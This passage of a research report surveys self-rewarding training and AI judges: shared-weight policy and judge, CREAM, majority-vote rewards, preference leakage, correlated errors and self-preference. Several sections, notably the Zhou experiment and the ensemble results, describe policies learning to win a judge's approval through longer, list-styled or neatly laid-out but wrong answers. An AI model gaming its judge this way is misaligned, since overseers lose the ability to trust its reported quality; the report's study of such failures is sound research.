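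Computing requirements would rise less. Fitting two models on half the data each takes about as much computation as fitting one on all of it, and each response still needs only one score. A second reward model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Using five folds would train each model on 80% of the labels, but fitting them would take four times as much computation as fitting one model on all the data, and the four additional models would take up about 64 gigabytes.

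The two reward models would also need a common scale, since one might score every response a point higher than the other. This offset cancels when the training algorithm compares responses to the same prompt. But if one model's scores are more spread out, the prompts it scores would have more influence on the policy. The developer could adjust for this by having both models score the same set of responses to prompts outside both halves.

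It is unclear whether the scheme would help overall. In Li and colleagues' experiment, results were no worse on familiar puzzles than on partly new ones, and in Malik and colleagues' experiment, two extra passes through the labels barely affected the final policy. If memorized labels do so little harm, losing half the data could easily do more harm. That might change if the reward model made several passes through noisy human labels.

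A developer could test whether sharing the labelled prompts does harm without building the two-fold scheme. The developer would fit one reward model to noisy human comparisons, train one policy on the same prompts and another on an equal number of new prompts from the same source, and have a new group of people compare the policies' outputs. If the policies were equally good, sharing the labelled prompts would be harmless in that setting. If the policy trained on new prompts were better, the developer could repeat the test with two-fold scoring to see whether it recovered the difference.

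## One model acting as both policy and judge

The two reward models in that scheme start as copies of the policy, but each then becomes a separate network. A developer could go further and use one network as both policy and overseer, so that every update to the policy also changes the overseer.

### An early attempt to share weights

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried sharing weights between the policy and the reward model in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, one of the first projects to train a language model on human comparisons. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to continue stories in a given style and to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Sharing weights looked attractive because training the network to write might make it better at scoring, and a reward model that improved along with the policy might be harder to exploit. It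 would also save computation, because only one network would have to read each response.

After several attempts, the researchers could not make one model work as both policy and judge. They blame the imbalance of data. They had at most 60,000 human-labelled samples for the reward model but trained the policy on 2 million responses, about 33 for every label. Training on equal amounts of both would have meant repeating the labels about 33 times, and the network would probably have memorized them. If it had gone through the labels only once, scoring would have made up about 3% of its training, and the 97% spent on the policy could have moved the shared weights away from the values that scoring needed. On the story tasks, where 5,000 labels were enough, there were 400 responses for every label.

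Ziegler and colleagues therefore kept two networks and trained the reward model for a single pass. When they collected new labels during a run, they restarted the reward model from the original language model, not from the current policy. They give no figures for the failed attempts, so it is hard to say how bad the overfitting was or whether a larger network would have avoided it.

### How self-rewarding training works

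A judge that grades in words needs no separate scoring output and far fewer labels. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used this to combine both jobs in a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters:

1. They fine-tuned the model on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. To make the grading examples, they had an earlier version of the model justify and score responses that people had already ranked, and kept the scores that agreed with the human ranking.
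2. A separate chat model, which never changed, wrote new prompts.
3. The model being trained wrote four responses to each prompt.
4. The same model graded each response out of five, three times, and they averaged the grades.
5. They paired the response with the highest grade and the one with the lowest, and dropped the prompt if the grades were equal.
6. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then repeated steps 2 to 6 with the new model.

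The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942. These are the results:

| Measure | Source of the verdicts | Human data only | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, wins against GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | GPT-4 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Known answers | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
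| ARC-Challenge, school science | Known answers | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |
| Model's accuracy as a judge, on pairs | Human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |

The win rate doubled, as judged by GPT-4. GPT-4 had not supplied the rewards, so the policy had no direct way to learn its quirks. But GPT-4 could still share a bias with the policy's own judge, and a preference for longer answers is an obvious candidate. The average response became 2.3 times as long over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get better grades. They also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and their preferences agreed with GPT-4's.

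Scores on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge fell slightly, which Yuan and colleagues think is unsurprising because the training prompts had little to do with such questions. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small even when GPT-4 did the grading, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of the earlier self-rewarding methods.

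Part of the oversight came from a different model. Every 200 training steps, Yuan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 2 compare the latest responses with the previous ones, and they used the results to decide when to stop training.

### Whether the judge improves with the policy

Yuan and colleagues argue that the policy and judge should share weights because a frozen reward model limits what the policy can learn. They add that human preferences may also limit a policy that is eventually meant to outperform people. Grading a response is an instruction-following task, so a model that gets better at following instructions should also get better at grading, and then produce better training pairs for the next round. They call this "a kind of virtuous circle" and expect the improvement to level off eventually.

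The judge's accuracy rose in both rounds without any new grading examples, but most of its skill came from people. Before training on the grading examples, the model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Those examples added 13.6 percentage points, and the two self-rewarding rounds together added 3.0. The test set had only 541 examples, so part of the 3.0-point gain may be chance. The share of top-graded responses that people had also ranked first rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2%.

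The test also used responses written by people. By the second round, the judge was grading much longer responses from a policy that had trained on its verdicts, and it could have been less accurate on those. The results are reasonable evidence that two rounds did not make the judge worse, but only weak evidence that the judge and the policy improve each other.

### How a wrong verdict compounds

When the policy and the judge share weights, a mistaken belief can make the policy more likely to write a wrong answer and the judge more likely to approve it. Training on that approval raises the probability of the answer, and because the same weights produce the verdicts, it can also make the judge more likely to approve the answer again.

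For example, suppose a model gives the wrong answer to a question 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. Each round, the judge compares the two answers many times. Training then changes the log-odds of the wrong answer (the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the right answer's) by the share of comparisons it won minus the share it lost. If the judge also prefers the wrong answer 60% of the time, the first round adds 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which raises the log-odds from 0.41 to 0.61 and the wrong answer's probability from 60% to 65%.

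The table follows the probability of the wrong answer with three different judges:

| Round | Judge always as mistaken as the policy | Frozen judge, mistaken 60% of the time | Judge that gains from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 57% |
| 2 | 71% | 69% | 51% |
| 3 | 79% | 73% | 44% |
| 4 | 87% | 77% | 33% |
| 5 | 93% | 80% | 21% |

When the policy and judge share weights, the error accelerates because each round of training makes the judge worse. Freezing the judge stops the acceleration but not the error, because the frozen judge keeps the mistakes it already had.

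In the last column, the judge shares the policy's belief but also checks the answers, as a student might by substituting a solution back into an equation. Checking halves the odds that the judge prefers the wrong answer, from 1.5 to 0.75 in the first round. Because the odds are now below 1, training moves the model toward the right answer, and each correction makes the next verdict more accurate. Halving the odds would not be enough if the model started out giving the wrong answer more than two thirds of the time.

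If checking gives no benefit, the tipping point is an initial error rate of 50%. A model that starts out wrong 40% of the time would be wrong 7% of the time after five rounds. The same feedback therefore reinforces the model's knowledge where it is mostly right and its errors where it is mostly wrong.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version with no separate judging step, in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current model. Each round of training is meant to double the gap between two responses' log-probabilities. If training did this exactly, a 60–40 split between two answers would become 69–31, then 84–16, then 96–4, regardless of which answer was right.

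### Training on majority votes

A model can also judge its own answers by voting. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes Self-Rewarded Training, in which the model answers each question several times and the most common answer serves as the label, so the labels change as the model changes.

Voting can add information that a single answer lacks. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time, a majority of five attempts is right 68% of the time. But if it is right 40% of the time and always makes the same mistake, the majority is right 32% of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* predicts that the majority-vote labels will be useful as long as the vote beats single answers in every round.

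A vote can meet that condition on average and still reward wrong answers on many questions. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on 70 of 100 questions. On the other 30, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Its average accuracy is 51%. If training on one question did not affect the others, accuracy would rise to 70%, but the model would always give the wrong answer to the other 30 questions. Every vote would then be unanimous, so the votes could not improve the model further or show which answers to doubt.

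In practice, training on one question affects the model's answers to others, and a model could earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reports that performance collapsed as training on majority votes continued.

### CREAM and agreement between rounds

Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried to slow the loop by comparing the judge with its previous version. They used Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with about 7 billion parameters. Models of this size did poorly at grading responses in words, so the researchers scored each response by its log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the initial model. A response therefore ranks highly if earlier training made it more likely, which is a direct form of the loop above.

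In each round, the model writes five responses to a prompt. The current model and the previous round's model both rank them, and CREAM calculates the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order. The average over all prompts is the consistency rate, C. The training loss is then:

loss = C × (loss for the current ranking) + (1 − C) × (loss for the reversed ranking)

If C is 0.8, training pushes the probability that the top response beats the bottom one towards 80%, whereas ordinary self-rewarding pushes it towards 100%. This resembles the smoothed labels that Zhu and colleagues used to stop a reward model from fitting single comparisons too closely.

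Wang and colleagues measured average accuracy on five benchmarks with known answers, including GSM8K:

| Self-rewarding rounds | Llama 3, ordinary | Llama 3, CREAM | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, CREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2% | 80.2% | 49.4% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 81.0% | 81.7% | 48.0% | 48.8% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 83.4% | 40.1% | 50.5% |
| 3 | 79.3% | 83.7% | – | – |
| 4 | 75.6% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 5 | 68.6% | 82.7% | – | – |

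Ordinary self-rewarding made the weaker model worse from the first round. The stronger model improved slightly, then got worse at an increasing rate, which is roughly what we would expect from the simple loop when an error grows. CREAM prevented most of this damage.

CREAM uses one consistency rate for the whole round, so it weakens every label equally, however doubtful each one is. In the first round the rate was 0.39, which gave the reversed ranking more weight than the current one. Part of CREAM's benefit may therefore come simply from giving self-generated labels less weight. A version with a fixed rate, chosen by hand, reached 81.3% with Llama 3 after two rounds. That is better than ordinary self-rewarding but two points below CREAM, so adjusting the rate each round also seems to help.

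Checking whether the rankings from two rounds agree cannot reveal an error that appears in both. In the second round, the two rankings agreed on 92% of pairs, but Wang and colleagues report a ranking accuracy of at most 70%. If both figures applied to the same pairs, both rankings would be wrong on at least 22% of them.

Outside information made a much bigger difference to the weaker model, Llama 2. Wang and colleagues also trained on rankings that a separate reward model produced with help from the correct answers to the benchmarks' training questions. After two rounds, Llama 2 had gained 10.0 points from these rankings, compared with 1.2 from CREAM. Llama 3 scored slightly higher with CREAM (83.4%) than with the outside rankings (82.1%).

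They also kept the model's own rankings but calculated the consistency rate from the outside rewards instead of the previous round. After one round, this raised Llama 2's average by 1.3 points compared with ordinary CREAM and left Llama 3's almost unchanged. The more independent check therefore mainly helped Llama 2, whose own judgement was poor.

### A self-judged tournament of moral arguments

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) trained a policy and a judge with shared weights, then tested them separately. The study used Google's Gemma-4 4B and 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature, including *Les Misérables*. A logic program had confirmed that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties in any of the dilemmas.

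The policy wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, giving 56 verdicts per prompt. If the verdict on a pair changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward. Each training step changed the judge along with the policy.

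| Role | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Policy | Picks the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |
| Policy | Sides with whoever tells the story, from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Judge | Gives no stable verdict on a pair of human-written arguments | 33.5% | 47.3% |
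| Judge | Agrees with people on pairs that both versions could decide | 82.4% | 82.2% |

The policy became more consistent but not more accurate. It used "must" and "should" much more often, the words the reward favoured most strongly. It also accepted users' framing of problems more readily.

The judge didn't improve with the policy. When it reached a stable verdict, it was about as accurate as before, but it reached one less often. This counts against a general rule that a better policy makes a better judge. However, the model was far smaller than Yuan and colleagues' and did not become a better policy in every respect. The judge was tested on human-written arguments, so its accuracy on the policy's own arguments is unknown.

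De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues say they never trained a policy against a fixed judge, so they cannot tell whether shared weights caused the change in style or whether any judge of argument quality would have rewarded it. They also say the judge may have preferred text like its own, a bias called self-preference. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge would show the effect of updating the judge, and using the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 would show whether a stronger judge rewards the same style. The researchers trained each version of their method only once, but the greater consistency appeared in all three versions. None did better on the fables than the original model.

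### A model's own consensus and other models' consensus

If majority votes are a poor reward because one model keeps making the same mistakes, votes from other models should be a better one. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) found that the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for models from the same family, and 0.47 for models from different families.

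Liu's formula shows what these figures mean for a vote. It assumes that questions vary in difficulty, so that a hard question raises every model's chance of error. For four answers that are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | All four answers wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.2% |
| 0.47 (different families) | 6.4% |
| 0.68 (one model, repeated) | 11.2% |

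Using models from different families nearly halves the share of questions on which no answer is right, but the share is still about 40 times as high as it would be if errors were independent.

Liu also had Qwen3-235B write 12 answers to each question and compared ways of choosing among them. On 674 olympiad problems, choosing by the model's own grades gave a correct answer 62.2% of the time, a majority vote among its answers 65.4%, and a panel of four models 72.6%. Choosing by the model's own grades did worse than the majority vote on five of the seven benchmarks.

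The panel might have won because its members were more accurate, not because their mistakes differed. Liu therefore compared votes by different models with votes by repeated samples from the same models, keeping average accuracy equal. On AIME 2024, the mixed votes were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. On AIME 2025 and the science benchmark GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and +3.6 points, so using different models helps only where their errors differ.

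Liu then used consensus as a training signal. The policy wrote several solutions to each problem, and training continued on those whose final answer matched a reference answer. The reference was either the policy's own majority answer, the consensus of other models or the true answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, these were the gains for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Source of the reference answer | Gain in accuracy |
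|---|---|
| The policy's own majority | 1.5 points |
| Consensus of other models | 4.5 points |
| True answers | 5.5 points |

Using other models' consensus answers gave most of the gain that true answers gave, while using the policy's own majority answers gave about a quarter. With a larger policy of 7 billion parameters, the two methods gave similar gains. This may be because the larger policy's majority answers were already right on most of the problems, which left fewer mistakes for other models to correct.

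Liu trained each version only once, and the 3-point advantage of other models' consensus is 15 problems, so a different random seed could change it noticeably. Unlike Liu's voting comparison, the training comparison also doesn't control for accuracy. Other models' answers may have helped the small policy because they were right more often, even if their remaining errors were no more independent. To separate the effects of accuracy and independence, a developer could discard some of the other models' correct answers until both sets of reference answers were equally accurate, then train on equal numbers from each.

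Different models can also agree on a wrong answer. On GPQA, all four models in Liu's panel gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 questions. Two of these were grading mistakes. On one of the other four, every model gave the energy released in a chemical reaction per mole, as textbooks usually do, while the answer key gave it per gram.

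## Judges related to the model they assess

The four models in Liu's panel were separate networks, yet they sometimes gave the same wrong answer. Models can be related without sharing weights or human labels. One may have learned from text that the other wrote, or both may have learned from many of the same websites. Giving a judge and a policy different training examples does not remove either kind of relationship.

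### How a preference travels through synthetic text

Developers often train a small model, the student, on answers written by a larger model, because this costs much less than paying people to write them. They often also use a large model to judge the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the model that wrote the answers and the judge are the same or closely related.

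Researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of the pretrained model Mistral 7B on each model's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then compared these student models' responses to 1,305 benchmark questions.

The preference leakage score compares two judges, A and B, and the two students that learned from them. For student A, the calculation is:

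inflation = (win rate according to judge A − average win rate across both judges) / average win rate across both judges

The score is the average of the two students' inflation. Suppose student A beats student B 60% of the time according to judge A and 40% according to judge B. The average is 50%, so student A's inflation is 10/50, or 20%. Student B's inflation is also 20%, so the score is 20%. A real difference in quality between the students largely cancels out, because it changes a student's win rate with both judges.

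These are the scores for the GPT and Gemini students:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers, to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The writer learned from the judge's answers, to different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

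The second and third rows, the inheritance settings, involve two generations of students. One Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's answers, another trained on the first model's answers, and GPT-4o judged the second. Most of the preference remained even though the second student never trained on anything GPT-4o wrote. Using different prompts for the two generations did not reduce it.

The lower scores in the last two rows suggest that more distant relatives share fewer preferences. But the judges in the last row, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, were also weaker models. A judge that picked winners at random would produce a score of about zero, so noisier verdicts may explain part of the drop.

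One pair of judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, showed almost no leakage, with leakage scores of −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for students based on Qwen 2.5. The score measures only differences between judges, so it would also be close to zero if both judges overrated both students equally.

A judge can come to favor its student without any human labels passing between them. Suppose a large model often opens with a one-line summary followed by a list, and also rates such answers highly. Its student picks up the habit from thousands of examples and uses it on new questions, where the large model, as judge, rewards it. A small classifier could tell which of the three students wrote a response 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The judges did little or no better than chance at recognizing their own students, so their preference doesn't seem to depend on explicitly recognizing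 the source.

To test the role of style, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the responses while keeping their meaning. This lowered the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, but the Llama–Gemini score only from 18.8% to 14.6%. Style therefore accounts for about half of the leakage for the first pair and less than a quarter for the second.

When students learned through DPO from the large models' choices between pairs of responses, the score was 5.2%. Students evidently pick up more of a model's habits by imitating its text than by learning from its choices.

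A model that writes test questions can gain a similar advantage. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges on conversations that a language model generates. When Claude Opus 4.7 replaced GPT-5.5 as the generator, GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times.

*Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) distinguishes a judge's bias toward its own model family from leakage, a fault in how developers set up training and evaluation. Developers can prevent leakage by choosing an unrelated judge, if one is available.

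### Shared mistakes across companies

Choosing a judge from another company is an obvious start, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. A standard measure of similarity compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often they would match by chance:

(observed match − chance match) / (1 − chance match)

Two models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions if their errors were independent. If they match on 91%, they are 9 percentage points above that level out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability each model gives to every option. They found that the mistakes of popular models become more alike as the models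 become more capable.

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge written answers to exam questions without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B passed 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5 7B but 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was right more often on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% versus 41%).

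The study also found that when a weak overseer labelled training data for a stronger model, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company added between two and seven percentage points to the rate of agreement. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

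Random choice is a low baseline for shared mistakes, since exam writers include tempting wrong options that could fool two unrelated models. Whatever the cause, a judge that shares a model's mistake will approve it. The judges in this study therefore overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially related ones, and understated the accuracy of stronger models.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 without the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

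Two models' errors can have a correlation of 0.77 even if the models don't reason alike. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so each outcome moves both errors in the same direction. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and independently pick numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of 0.86. The correlation of 0.77 does show, however, that averaging the models' forecasts would remove little of the error.

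### How many independent judges a panel is worth

If each of n judges has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of their average error is:

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

With m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three judges with ρ = 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise this number above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

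The formula assumes that all the judges have the same error variance and that the developer weights them equally. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) also assumes that every pair is about equally correlated. If some pairs are much more correlated than others, the formula still gives the right variance for a simple average, but it doesn't show whether a cluster of judges could swing a vote together.

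Correlation also doesn't measure constant bias. On average, Spiro's three models overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would preserve most of that bias.

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. A second method that does not assume equal correlations gave almost the same result. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. On two other datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

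Hossain and colleagues compared panels of newer judges on 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Average judge's accuracy | Majority vote's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 87% | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| All six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 89% | 90.0% |
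| Frontier and small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

The effective number measures how much the judges duplicate one another, not how good the panel is. The panel with the lowest effective number had the most accurate majority vote. Using judges from different companies didn't lower the average correlation, which was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

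Mistakes in the reference labels could account for part of the high correlation among accurate judges. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and two judges independently err on 5% of items. Both judges will usually contradict the wrong labels, so their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.33, even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Wrong labels could also help explain why more capable models were found to make more similar errors, because they account for a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors.

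The effective number can also rise as a panel gets worse. In an artificial test, Hossain and colleagues reversed the labels on pairs where judges that favour one position in the prompt had strongly supported one response, so that the majority was nearly always wrong on those pairs. With 20% of labels reversed, the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. All these figures describe judges scoring fixed responses, whereas a policy trained against a panel could learn to exploit the errors the judges share.

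### Reward models with different pretraining

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of ancestry, because models from different companies differ in many ways at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came much closer. They pretrained five copies of a language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text each copy saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times on the same preference data with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per size.

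The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining seed also scored each other's choices higher than the other models did.

The researchers then averaged the scores of five reward models, a combination called an ensemble, and used it to choose among summaries of Reddit posts. A larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with the starting policy's:

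| Reward model used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five with different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Changing the pretraining seed more than doubled the gain from using an ensemble. It turned some of the error the models had in common into error specific to each model, which averaging could reduce. Eisenstein and colleagues note that Anthropic's two reward models were fitted to separate halves of the comparisons but shared their pretraining, so the gap between their scores may have understated how far the policy exploited its reward model.

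Even the more varied ensemble missed some errors. After policy training on the helpfulness data, about half the responses were lists, compared with about 8% of those in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so averaging could not remove them. The members had all learned from the same preference data and from samples of the same web text, and the experiment can't show which was responsible.

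The larger reward model had learned from the same preference data as the ensemble. PaLM 2, a language model that was not trained on that data, detected more cases where further training made the responses worse.

### When a judge's own answers are better

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. The strongest model in a comparison should win most of the time, even when it is the judge. Measuring undeserved self-preference therefore requires an estimate of quality that is independent of the judge.

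*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference by taking the win rate a model gives its own answers and subtracting the win rate they get from the combined verdict of three other models, called the gold judgment. Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers against those of Llama 3.1 70B, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold judgment was 54.5%. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0%, so comparing only the two models' verdicts would have wrongly suggested that Qwen favored itself. Smaller models showed much more bias. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters overrated itself by 41.7 points, and one with 14 billion did so by 2.1 points.

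The gold judges are language models, so they can share errors with the judge under test. Chen and colleagues compared the gold judges' verdicts with human verdicts on 100 pairs of responses, and the verdicts agreed on 74% of the pairs.

Another approach is to keep the candidate the same and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models, in which no judge assessed its own responses. The obvious measure, how much more a judge supports its own family than other families, made Qwen look biased by 16 points and Yi not at all. That measure almost exactly followed the quality of each family's responses. Comparing judges on the same responses gave a different picture:

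| Family that wrote the responses | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

Each judge favored its own model family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. Controlling for human verdicts barely changed the estimated effect. Familiarity seems to explain part of it, because judges assigned about twice as much probability to each token of their own family's text as to each token of other text. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61%.

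*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) combines human labels with control judges in a benchmark of 2,205 response pairs in seven languages. Suppose people favour a model's responses 50% of the time, a related judge 62% and unrelated judges 55%. The related judge exceeds the human figure by 12 points, of which 5 reflect something that judges in general like, such as length, and the other 7 are self-preference.

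By this measure, nine of the twelve combinations of a judge and a related model showed self-preference of 5.2 to 11.0 points, and the other three were negative. GPT-4o mini favoured its own responses by 10.0 points but marked down those of GPT-4 by 7.0, so a judge does not always favour models from its own family. Only one person labelled each pair, and another reviewed their work, so some of these differences may reflect individual taste.

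Mikhailov and colleagues also found that the five best judges agreed with one another more than they agreed with people. On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict, which differed from the human label. Judges from the same model family agreed barely more than judges from different families, which suggests that most of their shared error did not come from belonging to the same family.

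Not every study finds undeserved self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the judges' apparent preference for their own responses disappeared after the analysis controlled for quality and excluded two judges that were poor at distinguishing between responses. Nearly every other judge also gave Kimi K2.6, the model with the largest apparent self-preference, some of its highest ratings.

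Tasks with known answers offer a stricter test, because a judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one has clearly made a mistake. But the judge may have made that mistake because the question was hard. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

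Mahbub and Feng (2026) studied why judges choose their own wrong answers over a competitor's correct ones, using questions about long passages (*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*). Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge more likely to choose the competitor's correct answer, so style was part of the cause. They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. This made the judge more likely to choose its own wrong answer, even though it should have removed the remaining bias. With no difference in style between the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with.

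## A self-judging model checked against hidden answers

A judge's verdicts cannot show whether the judge is approving mistakes. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts and checked its answers against an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge received. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

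### Training without the answer key

The main experiment used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters as both policy and judge. Each run had two rounds of self-rewarding training on school mathematics questions from GSM8K:

1. The policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions from GSM8K's training set.
2. The judge read each question and answer, without the correct answer, and gave a score from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.5 was a pass.
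3. Zhou paired answers that passed with answers to the same question that failed.
4. DPO trained the policy to prefer the answers that had passed.

For the audit, the policy answered GSM8K's 1,319 test questions, and a program compared its final answers with the key. The answers are whole numbers, which leaves little room for dispute about which are right.

The training and test questions did not overlap, so the policy couldn't have raised its pass rate by memorizing which answers the judge had approved. It must have learned a way of answering that also convinced the judge on new questions, so separate examples alone did not prevent the failure. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes. They were shorter on average than the earlier ones, so a check for padding would have missed them.

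As a control, Zhou repeated the training with rewards based on the true answers. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy changed by less than one point. In the matching runs with the judge's rewards, the pass rate rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflated pass rate therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not from DPO or the choice of questions. But even perfect rewards improved accuracy only slightly, so the flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judge than the rising pass rate.

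### How large the gap can get

The judge's pass rate depends on two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of right answers that it fails:

pass rate = accuracy × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate

Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives the gap between the judge's pass rate and the truth:

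gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The gap is largest when the judge passes every answer, which makes the false-positive rate 1 and the false-negative rate 0, so it cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. The gap is at most 5 points for a policy that is right 95% of the time and at most 80 points for one that is right 20% of the time.

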